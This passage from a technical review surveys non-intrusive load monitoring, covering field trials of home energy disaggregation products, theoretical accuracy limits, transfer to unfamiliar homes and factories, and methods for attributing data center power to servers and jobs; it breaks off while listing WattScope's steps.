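The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which had paid for Hart's work, tested several products in a laboratory where appliances ran on a schedule that imitated an average family home. In an August 2013 presentation, Gomatom and Holmes of EPRI reported that the best accuracy at 15-minute intervals was about 87%. "Accuracy" here meant how close the estimated energy came to the metered energy, so the figure is not comparable with the on/off accuracy defined above. Heating, cooling and water heating were the easiest loads, and dryers and refrigerators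 were the hardest. One software-only product estimated the energy of refrigerators, freezers and dryers with 69% to 76% accuracy, and overestimated every load it found. Products that analyzed the electrical waveform with their own hardware seemed more accurate but cost more over five years.

Load disaggregation was harder in occupied homes. The Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance, a regional group that promotes efficient technology, installed disaggregation products in homes that already had a meter on each major appliance. Mayhorn, Sullivan and colleagues (2015) analyzed the data for PNNL in *Characteristics and Performance of Existing Load Disaggregation Technologies*. The best of three products estimated the daily energy of simple on/off loads, such as dryers and water heaters, with about 70% accuracy, but only after analysts had corrected its labels by hand. A later PNNL paper reports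 that the study covered 30 homes, while the laboratory's 2016 review lists a sample of four.

A product can get a fairly good energy score while tracking the wrong appliance. In that study, one product's estimate for a refrigerator was 72.4% accurate over 24 weeks. But when Mayhorn and colleagues plotted a single day, they saw that the product was following the water heater, whose few large bursts happened to use about as much energy as the refrigerator's steady cycling.

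Two other trials from this period used smart-meter data. A 2015 Pecan Street assessment tested one product on a year of 15-minute readings from 264 homes, and its monthly estimates for four major appliances were off by 30% to 45% on average. A 2014 trial for a San Diego utility compared four products. The best one was 74% to 88% accurate for electric vehicles, pool pumps and refrigerators. Results improved with ten-second data and with a survey of the appliances in each home.

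*A Field Study of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring Devices* (Mayhorn, Butzbaugh and Meier, 2023) describes the most thorough test, a more recent trial in eight homes near Portland, Oregon, that ran from June 2018 to December 2020. The researchers chose three products from the eight vendors that answered a questionnaire, and compared each product's daily energy estimates with readings from meters on eight kinds of appliance. They rated a match rate of 70% or more as good, 50% to 70% as fair, and anything lower as poor.

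Two of the products did not last. One read the utility's meter with an optical sensor and detected six of the eight kinds of load, all poorly. The other had data and communication problems, and the researchers removed it after four months. The third, product A, sampled current and voltage about a million times a second. The company Sense has said its home monitor was product A in PNNL's tests of 2018 and 2019, and that its technology has changed a great deal since.

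Product A's estimates were good for water heaters, fair for refrigerators, dryers and air conditioners, and poor for cooking equipment, furnace fans, clothes washers and dishwashers. It usually underestimated energy use, by an average of 0.76 kilowatt-hours a day for refrigerators and 1.41 for water heaters. The product lost about 8% of its data over 18 months.

Even these ratings are generous, because Mayhorn and colleagues ignored the product's labels when matching its outputs to appliances. Labels such as "Heat 1" or "Motor" often don't identify a particular appliance. For each appliance, the researchers tried every combination of up to three outputs and scored the one that best fitted the appliance's meter readings. In one home, the product had labeled a heat pump as a motor. The heat pump would have scored zero by its label, but it scored 59% under this procedure. The procedure is a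 fair way to measure energy estimation alone, but it would not suit a verifier, who needs to know what the load is.

The ratings also exclude appliances that the product never detected, so the three dryers it missed, out of six in the trial, did not lower its score for dryers. A typical home had two or more undetected appliances.

Few field tests have covered commercial buildings, which are closer to data centers in size. In *Practical limits to the use of non-intrusive load monitoring in commercial buildings*, Meier and Cautley (2021) installed a system in three mid-sized buildings, where it largely failed to identify specific loads. They blamed the number and complexity of the loads, the difficulty of interpreting small changes in power, and the system's inability to identify equipment that never switches off.

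## Loads that overlap or resemble each other

Meier and Cautley attributed their system's failure in commercial buildings partly to the number of loads. Even a modest number of loads makes a single meter reading ambiguous.

### How many combinations fit one reading

Twenty loads that are each either on or off can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A meter that reports whole watts from 0 to 10,000 has about 10,000 possible readings, so each one fits about 100 combinations on average. Readings in the middle of the range usually fit far more, because there are 184,756 ways to have ten of the twenty loads on but only 190 ways to have two on. If the meter may be off by 5 watts in either direction, the average rises to about 1,150 combinations per reading.

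Multi-state loads multiply the possibilities further. If N₂ loads have two states, N₃ have three, and so on, the number of combinations is:

M = 2^N₂ · 3^N₃ · 4^N₄ · …

If five of the twenty loads had three states instead of two, there would be almost 8 million combinations.

In *Complexity of Power Draws for Load Disaggregation* (2015), Egarter, Pöchacker and Elmenreich measured how often combinations of appliances look alike in practice. In their example, three appliances draw 10, 20 and 35 watts. The two smaller ones together draw 30 watts, which a slightly inaccurate meter could make look like the 35-watt appliance running alone. To score this risk, they draw a bell curve around each possible total, as wide as the measurement uncertainty. The score for a total is the sum of its curve's overlaps with every curve, including itself. A score of 1 usually means that no other combination looks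 similar, and a score of 2 can mean that one other combination looks identical.

They calculated scores for six appliances in each of nine houses. Over every possible combination of appliances, the houses' average scores ranged from 2.2 to 24.4. Over the readings that occurred during half a day, they ranged from only 0.5 to 4.9, partly because people rarely run many appliances together. (Scores can fall below 1 because a reading may lie between the possible totals, and because zero watts scores 0.5.) The average fell from 24.4 to 3.7 in one house, but only from 6.5 to 4.9 in another.

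Egarter and colleagues also ran a disaggregation program on these houses. In one, the program modeled a washing machine as drawing 80 watts and a computer as drawing 90. The computer used 0.49 kilowatt-hours, but the program attributed only 0.26 to it. It attributed 0.34 to the washing machine, which had used 0.002. The estimated total for all six appliances was correct, at 1.27 kilowatt-hours, so a check against the meter would have missed the error. It would also miss the error when event matching swaps a heater and a kettle.

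### What earlier readings and habits rule out

A series of readings is much less ambiguous than a single one. Suppose that 100 combinations fit the current reading, that only one load switches at a time, and that all twenty loads draw clearly different amounts. If the total then rises by 150 watts, the 150-watt load must have just switched on, which typically rules out the half or so of the combinations in which it was already on. Each switch by a different load halves the number again, so after about seven loads have switched, only one combination is likely to remain.

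This reasoning fails if several loads cause steps of about the same size. The analyst can then use knowledge of how often each load runs. Azizi, Beheshti and Bolouki (2021), in *Quantification of Disaggregation Difficulty with Respect to the Number of Meters*, give an example in which either of two appliances could have caused a step of 1,090 watts. Appliance A's steps average 1,080 watts with a standard deviation of 30, and appliance B's average 1,100 with a standard deviation of 40. The size of the step alone makes A only slightly more likely, at 57%. But A causes 25.8% of all events in the house and B only 12.9%. Weighting each appliance by its share of events gives:

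P(A) = 0.258 · f_A(1,090) / [0.258 · f_A(1,090) + 0.129 · f_B(1,090)] = 0.72

Here f_A and f_B are the heights of the two bell curves at 1,090 watts. An analyst who always chose A for steps of this size would be right 72% of the time, the best possible rate from this information. But the analyst would never attribute one of these steps to B, the less-used appliance, so the estimates for B would be affected most.

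Azizi and colleagues also proved that dividing the appliances among more meters never increases the average uncertainty. In a three-appliance example, one appliance resembles both of the others, and they report that giving it a separate meter halves their uncertainty score. The remaining two appliances have no steps of similar size, so by their formula the score should fall almost to zero, and the published figure probably understates the benefit.

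Daily routines can also separate similar loads, and NILMFormer uses clock times to take them into account. Iyengar, Irwin and Shenoy, in *Non-Intrusive Model Derivation*, distinguish between a device model, which describes how a load draws power while it runs, and a usage model, which describes when and how often people run it. Only the device model is the same in every home, so a program that relies on one household's habits may do worse in another.

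### A limit on any method

Some questions require much less than a full list of running loads. An analyst may only want to know whether a toaster or a kettle was on. The upper limit that Dong and colleagues derived applies to such questions and covers even methods not yet invented.

Without noise, the first scenario would produce a series of readings μ₀ and the second a series μ₁. The actual readings also contain random noise, which follows a bell curve and has the same spread in both scenarios. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the best an analyst can do is choose the one that makes the actual readings more probable. When the noise in each reading is independent and has standard deviation σ, this means choosing whichever series is closer to the readings. The distance between the two series, in units of noise, is:

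d = √( Σ (μ₁[t] − μ₀[t])² ) / σ

The analyst makes a mistake only if noise moves the readings more than halfway from the true series toward the other one. The best possible success rate is therefore:

Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random value from a standard bell curve is below z. If the two scenarios produce identical signals, d is zero and the success rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

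For example, two scenarios might differ by a steady 50 watts in a signal whose noise has a standard deviation of 100 watts. With n readings, d is 50√n/100.

| Independent readings | d | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 69% |
| 16 | 2 | 84% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

An analyst can detect a power difference much smaller than the noise if it lasts long enough. Doubling the difference helps as much as taking four times as many readings. This is one reason that thousands of chips changing their power at the same time may be detectable when a single chip is not.

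With 64 readings, the rule that gives 98% accuracy misses the target scenario about 2% of the time and raises false alarms at about the same rate. Dong and colleagues also give the best rule for an analyst who sets a maximum miss rate. If the analyst allows only one miss in 1,000, the same 64 readings produce false alarms in 18% of cases without the target.

Dong and colleagues applied their theory to a toaster and a kettle. They recorded the current of each 12 times a second, treated the recordings as the true signals, and calculated how the success rate would change with added noise. An analyst could detect whether the toaster was on until the noise became very large. If the toaster and kettle ran for the same length of time, noise variances orders of magnitude smaller were enough to stop the analyst from telling them apart. Even so, Dong and colleagues concluded that an analyst could probably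 distinguish the two at 12 readings a second.

Next, they fixed the noise variance at 1 and reduced the number of readings. With one reading every five seconds, even the best method was barely better than guessing, partly because they kept only one reading in 60. For a steady difference, that divides d by √60, or about 7.7, which would lower a 98% success rate to 60%. A meter that averaged all 60 readings would preserve nearly all the information about a steady difference, provided the noise in the readings was independent. The result therefore applies to meters that take occasional snapshots, and is not a reason to avoid five-second averages.

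They also compared six devices: a microwave, a toaster, a kettle, a computer monitor, a projector and an oscilloscope. With more than two possibilities, there is no simple formula for the best possible success rate, so they calculated it numerically. As the noise grows, it falls toward one in six, the same as guessing.

### How the assumptions affect the limit

The formula assumes that the analyst knows exactly what signal each scenario would produce. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the signals from examples or general knowledge. This cannot raise the success rate, because an analyst who knew the exact signals could always ignore that knowledge. Φ(d/2) is therefore still an upper limit, but real methods may fall well short of it.

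It also assumes that a load produces the same signal every time. Iyengar and colleagues describe exceptions, such as start-up surges and the random fluctuations of televisions and computers. If the whole signal in the 50-watt example also shifted up or down by a random amount each time, with a standard deviation of 50 watts, the best success rate with 64 readings would fall from 98% to 69%. More readings would hardly help, because they would all contain the same shift. If the shift came from another load that was already running, the analyst could remove it by comparing readings from before and after the event, but this would not work if the shift came from the appliance itself.

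Other departures from the assumptions can make the task easier. Two loads might draw the same average power, which makes d zero, while one fluctuates much more than the other. The formula assumes equal noise in both scenarios, so it would give a success rate of 50%, although an analyst could tell the loads apart by measuring the fluctuations. Dong and colleagues' more general result, which compares the probability of the readings under each scenario, still applies.

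The best possible success rate is also higher when one scenario is more likely than the other, but this may be of little use, just as always answering "off" scores well for a rarely used appliance. If one scenario in the 50-watt example occurs 90% of the time and the analyst has a single reading, the most accurate rule is to choose the common scenario almost every time, which means almost never detecting the rare one.

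### Accuracy as more loads run together

Homes often have many loads running at once. *COLD* (Kamyshev, Kriukov and Gryazina, 2021) reports that in UK-DALE house 1, between two and five loads were on for 55% of the time, six to nine for 31%, and ten or more for 14%, with a maximum of 23. But when at least one of the five appliances that researchers usually test was on, the other four were off 92% of the time. Kamyshev and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why published F1 scores often exceed 90%.

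One study tested heavier overlap by adding together recordings of individual appliances and training a network to name the types present in each five-second mixture. The recordings covered 55 types and included the shape of the current. The F1 score averaged 91% with two loads running and fell steadily as the number rose to ten, for an overall average of 79%. A simpler version of the test, with only five appliance types and at most four running at once, scored 95%.

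In Kamyshev and colleagues' test, five of the seven load types with the lowest scores were also among those that drew the least current. Fans were especially hard to detect because their current is close to a sine wave, like that of a kettle or water heater. Sine waves of the same frequency add up to another sine wave, so the shape of the combined current does not show how many loads contributed to it. Fans drew a peak of 0.73 amperes on average, compared with more than 11 for kettles and water heaters. The test was easier than identifying loads in a real house, because it used filtered recordings without any added noise.

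Moghimian Hoosh, Kamyshev and Ouerdane (2025) report in *Fusion-ResNet* that their network is "relatively robust" with up to 15 types of appliance running together, but their dataset has only 15 types. A program that always answered that every type was on would get a perfect F1 score with all 15 running and 0.8 with ten running. In Kamyshev and colleagues' test, which had 55 types, the same program would score about 0.3 with ten running. Robustness on a short list of types is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a building with many types of appliance.

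Barker, Leitner and Stoneman (2022), in *Identifying Impactful Devices on Disaggregation Performance*, kept the target appliances the same and changed only what else was running. They built artificial houses by adding together recordings of separately metered circuits. Each contained a refrigerator, a dishwasher, a microwave and a washing machine, plus 0 to 31 other circuits. The best method, a sequence-to-point network, had an average F1 score 59% lower with 31 other circuits than with none, and a mean absolute error eight times as high.

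Adding circuits lowered the refrigerator's scores the most. The microwave and washing machine were already hard to track, and adding circuits affected their scores less consistently.

A few of the added circuits caused much of the loss in accuracy. When Barker and colleagues removed the five most disruptive, they reversed 40% of the drop in F1 and 48% of the increase in error, and removing ten reversed about two-thirds of each. The worst were mostly loads that switched often, such as freezers and air conditioners, and high power mattered less. Background circuits of the same type as a target were not especially likely to be disruptive. These results suggest that a few extra meters on frequently cycling loads could improve the estimates for everything else.

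### The share of power that nobody has metered

In a real house, part of the total comes from loads that the researchers never metered separately. Klemenjak, Makonin and Elmenreich (2020), in *Investigating the Performance Gap between Testing on Real and Denoised Aggregates*, measured this share as the gap between the main meter and the sum of the appliance meters, divided by the main meter's total:

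Unmetered share = Σ |yₜ − Σᵢ xᵢ,ₜ| / Σ yₜ

yₜ is the main meter's reading at time t, and xᵢ,ₜ is the power of appliance i. Measurement errors also count toward the share. Across 17 buildings, the share ranged from 5.9% to 97%. It was not always small in buildings with many meters. For example, UK-DALE house 1 had 52 meters and a share of 33%.

Klemenjak and colleagues then trained and tested three methods on five appliances in each of three houses. They ran each test once on the real meter total and once on the sum of the appliance recordings. The table shows the average error of their sequence-to-point network over the five appliances in each house.

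| House | Unmetered share | MAE, real meter total | MAE, appliance recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO house 2 (Switzerland) | 5.9% | 10.3 W | 7.2 W |
| UK-DALE house 5 | 27.5% | 14.0 W | 9.5 W |
| REFIT house 2 | 65.1% | 17.2 W | 7.3 W |

In every house, the real total was harder to separate into appliances than the cleaned total. The gap was by far the largest in the REFIT house, where the network's error on the kettle rose from 3.2 watts with the cleaned total to 9.7 with the real one. But the gap was hardly larger in the UK-DALE house than in the Swiss house, although the UK-DALE house had an unmetered share almost five times as high. With only three houses and different appliances in each, Klemenjak and colleagues could not confirm a clear link between the unmetered share and the size of the gap.

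A likely explanation, based on Barker and colleagues' results, is that the unmetered share counts energy regardless of how the unmetered loads behave. An always-on router adds to the share every hour but never switches on or off, so it causes little confusion. A freezer that uses the same energy in bursts is much more likely to hide another appliance or be mistaken for one.

Unmetered loads in the real totals also made the methods report much more often that an appliance was running when it was off. Klemenjak and colleagues presume that the methods mistook other loads with similar power for the target appliance.

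## Unfamiliar buildings and unknown appliances

A method that works in the house that supplied its training data can fail in another house. The new house may have a different model of a familiar appliance, or a type of appliance that the training data lacked. It may also be in another country, where appliances, supply voltage and habits differ. Researchers have tested all three cases, and accuracy fell in each.

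### A familiar appliance in a new house

*Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (Ombiro, 2026) uses the REFIT recordings to measure how much it matters whether a program was trained on the house it is tested on. The programs had to decide from a house's total power whether each of five appliances was on. They used algorithms that need less computation than neural networks, such as decision trees. Ombiro tried 270 combinations of algorithm, input features and corrections for appliances that are rarely on.

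Each combination was tested in two ways. The mixed test pooled readings from all the houses, so the same houses supplied both training and test data. The new-house test held back three or four houses at a time and scored the program only on those. For each appliance, the table shows the F1 scores of the combination that did best in the mixed test.

| Appliance | Mixed test | New houses | Range across groups of new houses |
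|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0.556 | 0.474 | 0.292 to 0.580 |
| Washing machine | 0.532 | 0.474 | 0.330 to 0.537 |
| Dishwasher | 0.512 | 0.224 | 0.099 to 0.295 |
| Kettle | 0.570 | 0.421 | 0.229 to 0.591 |
| Microwave | 0.324 | 0.224 | 0.126 to 0.307 |

The score for dishwashers fell by more than half in new houses, where the program found only 16% of the readings at which a dishwasher was on, down from 38%. Ombiro suggests that the programs had learned when particular households run their dishwashers, which is of little use in other households. In a comparison of the best version of each algorithm, the choice of test houses explained 27% of the variation in new-house scores, while the choice of algorithm explained less than 5%.

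Refrigerators were on for almost a third of the readings, so a program that always answered "on" would have an F1 of about 0.48 for them, roughly what Ombiro's program achieved in new houses. This also affects the overall score, which fell from 0.548 to 0.447, because that score weights each appliance by its number of "on" readings, and refrigerators supply 79% of them.

Some design choices carried over to new houses. Adding simple statistics about the last two minutes of readings raised the average F1 by 52% in both tests. But the combination that scored best in the mixed test was never the best in new houses. For dishwashers, it scored 0.224 in new houses, while another scored 0.374. Ombiro could identify the better one only by looking at the test houses, so the comparison exaggerates what an analyst could gain. When Ombiro chose settings by holding out some of the training houses instead,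 the dishwasher's F1 improved by 0.110, but the overall score hardly changed.

A small neural network did only slightly better, with an overall F1 in new houses of 0.450, or 0.496 after Ombiro used some of the training houses to decide when to stop training and how confident the network should be before reporting "on". Published scores for larger networks on REFIT range from 0.78 to 0.91, but they come from different labels, data and ways of splitting the houses.

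Other results for unseen houses look much better, partly because of how researchers score them. In *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation*, NILMFormer had a balanced accuracy of 79% to 97% on the five appliances in a new UK-DALE house. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on "on" readings and accuracy on "off" readings. If an appliance is rarely on, false alarms on a small share of the "off" readings can outnumber the correct detections without lowering this average much. For the washing machine, NILMFormer's balanced accuracy was 91%, although no network in the test had an F1 above 0.28.

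### A new dataset or country

In *On Metrics to Assess the Transferability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Klemenjak, Faustine and colleagues trained nine methods to recognize one refrigerator in house 1 of the SynD dataset. They tested each method on two weeks of ten-second readings from that house and from eight houses in American, British and Swiss datasets. The table shows five of the nine methods.

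| Method | F1, training house | Average F1, eight other houses | MAE, training house | Average MAE, eight other houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-point network | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1.6 W | 43.0 W |
| Sequence-to-sequence network | 0.96 | 0.49 | 2.2 W | 42.9 W |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.93 | 0.51 | 3.1 W | 43.1 W |
| Factorial hidden Markov model | 0.83 | 0.55 | 8.5 W | 51.4 W |
| Hart's method | 0.31 | 0.56 | 40.3 W | 45.5 W |

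In the training house, the sequence-to-point network was narrowly the most accurate of these five. In the other houses, it had the lowest F1 of all nine methods. Hart's method did better in the other houses than in the training house, and there it beat three neural networks that had far outperformed it in the training house. The networks had probably learned to recognize one refrigerator rather than refrigerators in general. Training on a single house encourages this, so the results in the table are close to the worst case. A recurrent network, which is not in the table, had the best F1 in the other houses, at 0.61.

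The experiment can't separate the effect of a new house from that of a new dataset, because every unfamiliar house came from a different dataset. *Ask for Any Appliance* describes a test that changes only the dataset. Its model, FM4NILM, is a single network that takes the meter readings and a short written description of the appliance to find. The developers trained one version on seven public datasets and another on the same datasets without any REFIT data, then tested both on the same two REFIT houses.

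They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over the full range of detection thresholds. Random guessing scores roughly the fraction of time that the appliance is on. Removing REFIT from training lowered AUPRC from 47.5% to 28.9%, even though two other British datasets stayed in the training data. Pretraining the model on REFIT's total power readings, without appliance labels, raised the score to 34.2%. Adding five labeled recordings from other REFIT houses raised it only to 34.9%.

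### A type of appliance missing from training

FM4NILM also reports a test in which all microwave data, including separate recordings of microwaves, was removed from training and the model had to detect microwaves from a written description alone. The AUPRC was 13.2%, slightly better than chance. The same procedure gave 6.0% for dishwashers. The model averaged 62.5% on familiar requests, but that average includes refrigerators and other appliances that are easier to detect than microwaves, so only part of the gap comes from the missing training data.

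FM4NILM at least receives a request for the missing type. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of names cannot report that a load is on none of them. Suppose that a classifier knows only kettles, which draw about 2,000 watts, and microwaves, which draw about 1,200. Within each type, power varies with a standard deviation of 100 watts, and the two types are equally common. Someone switches on a 1,500-watt iron. The classifier calculates:

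P(microwave) = f_M(1,500) / [f_M(1,500) + f_K(1,500)] = 0.9997

Here f_M and f_K are the heights of the bell curves for microwaves and kettles at 1,500 watts. The iron is a poor match for a microwave, because it draws three standard deviations more than a typical one, but it is five standard deviations from a typical kettle. Because the probabilities of the known labels must add up to 1, the classifier gives "microwave" a probability close to 1, which means only that a microwave fits better than a kettle. Neural networks that choose one label from a list usually end with a similar division and can make the same mistake.

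One remedy is a reject option, which lets the program label a load "unknown" when no known type fits well. If the program in the example rejected anything more than 2.5 standard deviations from every known type, it would reject the iron. It would also reject about 1.2% of kettles and microwaves, and still label a 1,400-watt toaster a microwave. A stricter limit would catch more unknown loads but reject more known ones. Whatever the limit, the program can't detect an unknown load that draws the same power as a known one unless it also measures something else, such as reactive power. Liu and colleagues list several papers on detecting new appliances, including one from 2023 that uses generative networks. At a data center, a similar check could flag power use that the declared jobs don't account for.

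Clustering groups unexplained events that resemble one another, so an unknown load shows up as one recurring pattern. It can work well for detecting events and less well for measuring energy. *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in industrial settings*, a systematic review by Tanoni, Principi and Squartini (2024), cites work by Bernard and colleagues on mushroom farms and clinic kitchens. Bernard and colleagues' method assigned switching events to machines with an F1 of 98%, but its match rate was 62%. The clusters have no names, so someone who knows the site still has to label them, as Kolter and Jaakkola did with the patterns their method found.

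*Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Based on Image Load Signatures and Continual Learning* (Toirov, 2025) describes a program that flags unknown appliances for the user to name, then updates its model with the new labels. The hardest step, naming the appliance, therefore still requires someone with access to the building.

A few labeled examples help more with some appliances than with others. Giving FM4NILM ten recordings of microwaves from other homes raised its AUPRC on microwaves from 13.2% to 21.4%, without further training. A single recording gave 11.2%, no better than the description alone. For dishwashers, the score stayed at about 6% however many recordings the model received. Each recording has a fixed length, long enough to capture a microwave run of about a minute but only a fragment of a dishwasher cycle, which typically lasts more than an hour in REFIT. The benefit disappeared when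 more than one in five of the examples had the wrong label.

### General models from 2026

Ombiro's programs are small enough to run on a device in the home, but they use only about the last two minutes of data, which probably makes it harder to recognize a dishwasher from its whole cycle. They also need a separate detector for each of the five appliances and cannot recognize any others.

Garcia-Marrero, Petrone and Monmasson (2026), in *Lightweight and Scalable Transfer Learning Framework for Load Disaggregation*, use one network for all appliances and adjust it to each home. This is a form of transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned from one set of data on another. Their model, RefQuery, works in three steps:

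1. The researchers train a network on one month of data from the 20 REFIT homes. It learns to compare 80 minutes of meter readings with a "fingerprint" of an appliance and to estimate whether that appliance is on and how much power it draws.
2. In a new home, they leave the network unchanged. For each appliance, they start with a random fingerprint of 128 numbers and adjust it until the network's estimates match a few days of separate measurements.
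3. The network then uses the new fingerprints to monitor the home from its main meter alone.

Adapting to one appliance took about a minute on two processor cores, compared with more than an hour for each of the three comparison methods. The table shows F1 scores in two British and two American homes after adaptation on seven days of data.

| Appliance | UK-DALE house 1 | UK-DALE house 2 | REDD house 1 | REDD house 3 |
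|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dishwasher | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Washing machine | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Kettle | 0.75 | 0.87 | None | None |
| Microwave | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

These scores are much better than Ombiro's for everything except microwaves, although the tests differ in many ways. RefQuery failed on microwaves in every home, even though its mean absolute error on them in the first house was only 5.5 watts. Dishwashers and microwaves rarely ran in REDD house 3, so a few mistakes had a large effect. Reducing the adaptation data from seven days to one lowered the average F1 only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66 in UK-DALE house 1 and from 0.65 to 0.61 in REDD house 1.

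The method still needs a separate meter on each appliance, although only for a day or a week. Garcia-Marrero and colleagues also chose periods so that every appliance ran during both adaptation and testing, which an installer could not arrange. They do not report scores without adaptation, so it is unclear how much the labels helped. The design allows users to add new types of appliance, but all five types in the test were also in the training data.

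FM4NILM needs no measurements from the new home. One version handled twelve combinations of appliance and dataset with an average event F1 of 55.6%, compared with 57.1% for the best set of twelve specialized networks, but its error while appliances were running was lower, at 252 watts against 324. The test used new houses only for REFIT. For REDD and UK-DALE, it used later periods from houses in the training data.

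The developers checked whether the model used the written descriptions. Replacing each one with a description of an electrically similar appliance lowered AUPRC from 62.5% to 27.4%, and shuffling the descriptions lowered it to 13.8%. With casually phrased descriptions, the model kept 92% of its score for refrigerators but only 35% to 44% for microwaves, kettles and dishwashers.

The model's main weakness is estimating power. When trained without REFIT, it underestimated the running power of every appliance in every household tested. In the REFIT homes, its estimates were typically half the true power. The model can't infer a particular machine's power from a written description, and the typical draw of a running dishwasher varied sevenfold between the test homes. The full version of the model overestimated total energy by a factor of 2.5. It assigned an average of 31.5 watts to appliances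 that were off, which adds up because most appliances are off nearly all the time.

The developers tried several ways of adding power information to the request, and none worked. Measuring the steps in the new home's own meter readings did help. Pairing each rise in power with its matching fall, much as Hart did, reduced the running-power error in UK-DALE from 753 to 470 watts.

### Offices and factories

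Nearly all of this work concerns homes, which contain much the same appliances everywhere. Factories have much less equipment in common. Tanoni and colleagues compared the equipment in published studies of industrial sites, from dairy farms to cement plants, and found that only vacuum pumps, washing machines and heat pumps appeared in more than one kind of site.

Industrial machines are also harder to separate. Most industrial equipment is controlled by variable-speed drives, which continuously adjust how fast a motor turns, so its power drifts up and down without the clear steps that Hart's method needs. Machines often run at the same time because they belong to the same production process. In a Brazilian poultry feed factory that supplied one of the main public datasets, all eight metered loads, including two pelletizers, two milling machines and two exhaust fans, ran together during working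 hours. If both machines of a pair draw the same power, the total can show that one of them has stopped but not which one. Unmetered equipment used another 27% of the factory's energy.

Reactive power is more useful in factories than in homes. The ratio of reactive power to real energy was about three times as high in two industrial datasets as in a household one, and several studies used reactive power to separate machines that drew similar real power.

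Companies are reluctant to publish measurements that might reveal how they make their products. More than half of the studies in the review used data the researchers had collected themselves, most of which is not public. The public recordings from working factories cover less than four months each, while some household datasets cover two years or more. Factories may need longer records than homes because production schedules change irregularly.

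The review found that household methods transferred poorly. Kalinke and colleagues (2021) tested the methods in the NILMTK toolkit on the poultry feed factory and on a German electronics factory. They used the normalized disaggregation error:

NDE = Σ (ŷₜ − yₜ)² / Σ yₜ²

A program that always answered zero would have an error of 1. The best methods had errors of 0.16 at the feed factory and 0.58 at the electronics factory, but the averages across all methods were 2.66 and 152.65, so many of the estimates were far worse than always answering zero. Tanoni and colleagues attribute the difference between the sites partly to the electronics factory having more multi-state and continuously variable machines.

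Methods designed for industry have since reduced the error at the feed factory to about 0.01. All the data comes from that one site, so the result does not show how well the methods would work in another factory. Tanoni and colleagues also had trouble comparing studies. One tested its method on the same data used to choose its settings, and another reported perfect accuracy on 11 of more than 47 load categories without listing which ones. They recommend putting separate meters on some machines as an intermediate step, and note that most commercial monitoring in industry still relies on such meters.

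Researchers can simulate data when they lack measurements. Internò, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Energy Disaggregation with Digital Twin-generated Dataset and Efficient Data Augmentation*, modeled an office, a dealership and a logistics center, each in Germany, Los Angeles and Tokyo. A digital twin is a detailed simulation of a physical system, here a building's heating, cooling and generating equipment. The simulation produced a year of one-minute readings for each of the nine sites. Its annual total for the German office was within 3% of measurements from a real building. The researchers did not calibrate the other eight sites against real buildings.

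They trained a network to estimate the output of a generator that burns natural gas to produce electricity and heat, then tested the network on the logistics center in Los Angeles. The generator there is rated at 900 kilowatts, compared with 340 at the German office.

| Training data | Normalized error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| German office | 0.451 | 155 kW |
| German office and dealership | 0.305 | 132 kW |
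| Randomly rescaled copies, 20 times as much data as the office alone | 0.290 | 127 kW |
| German office with targeted rescaling | 0.127 | 80 kW |
| German office and dealership with targeted rescaling | 0.093 | 69 kW |
| The Los Angeles site itself | 0.009 | 21 kW |

Targeted rescaling creates extra training data by multiplying each load's power by s · (1 − p), where p is the load's share of the site's energy and s is a number the researchers choose, here 1.73. At the office, this reduced the background load, which accounts for 60% of the energy, by 31% and increased the generator's output by 41%, giving the network examples in which the generator was a larger part of the total. In a separate test, the researchers varied the office's background load from zero to twice its normal level after training. Targeted rescaling reduced the average error from 0.223 to 0.040.

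Internò and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the networks trained with targeted rescaling and the one trained on the Los Angeles site, but the best of the networks trained with rescaling still had ten times the normalized error of the Los Angeles network. They tested only on simulated sites, which were easier than real ones because the total was exactly the sum of five simulated components, one of which combined all the small loads. They acknowledge that their data may not fully represent the unlabeled equipment and measurement noise of real buildings.

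## Assigning a data center's power to known jobs

Data center operators want to know how much power each server and each customer uses, so that they can account for energy, plan cooling and avoid overloading circuits. But many servers have no power sensor, and the meters are usually on the units that supply whole racks. The utilities that paid for Hart's work had a similar problem, but data center operators run the computers themselves and can look up what each one is doing.

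### Splitting a total between servers

In *NIPD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2016) explain why household methods do not carry over directly to data centers. Servers seldom switch on or off, so they cause few events, and a data center may hold hundreds of servers with the same power rating, so they cannot be distinguished by their load signatures. Tang and colleagues instead used the servers' internal states, such as how busy the processor and disk are. These states usually differ at any given moment, even between identical servers doing the same kind of work.

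The method learns a formula that converts a server's state into watts. In an invented example, a server draws a constant amount plus a fixed number of watts for each percentage point of processor use. Two identical servers share a meter, which reads 320 watts when they are 20% and 40% busy and 400 watts when they are 60% and 80% busy. The only formula of this kind that fits both readings is 130 watts plus one watt per percentage point. The servers were therefore drawing 150 and 170 watts at the first reading, which can be calculated without metering them individually.

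If the two servers were different models, an analyst could use more readings to work out how each one's power draw changes with its workload, but could find only the sum of their idle draws unless one switched off. Similarly, a household analyst can't separate the draw of a router from that of a smoke alarm, because both are always on.

Tang and colleagues tested their method on 326 servers. Its average error was 2.2% for racks and, for single servers, 7.5% at peak power and 9.6% at idle. These are good results, and the method required no new meters. However, it needs a continuous report on the state of every server, which the operator would supply at a site under inspection.

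### WattScope

*WattScope* (2023) is the most direct adaptation of NILM to data centers. It applies household disaggregation software to the meter on a server or rack, with computing jobs in place of appliances. Cloud servers often run jobs for many customers at once, each in its own virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). The server's meter records only the jobs' combined power use.

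WattScope works in three steps:

1. An external meter records the total power of the server or rack.
2. The job scheduler, the software that decides which job runs where, supplies information about the jobs behind that meter.
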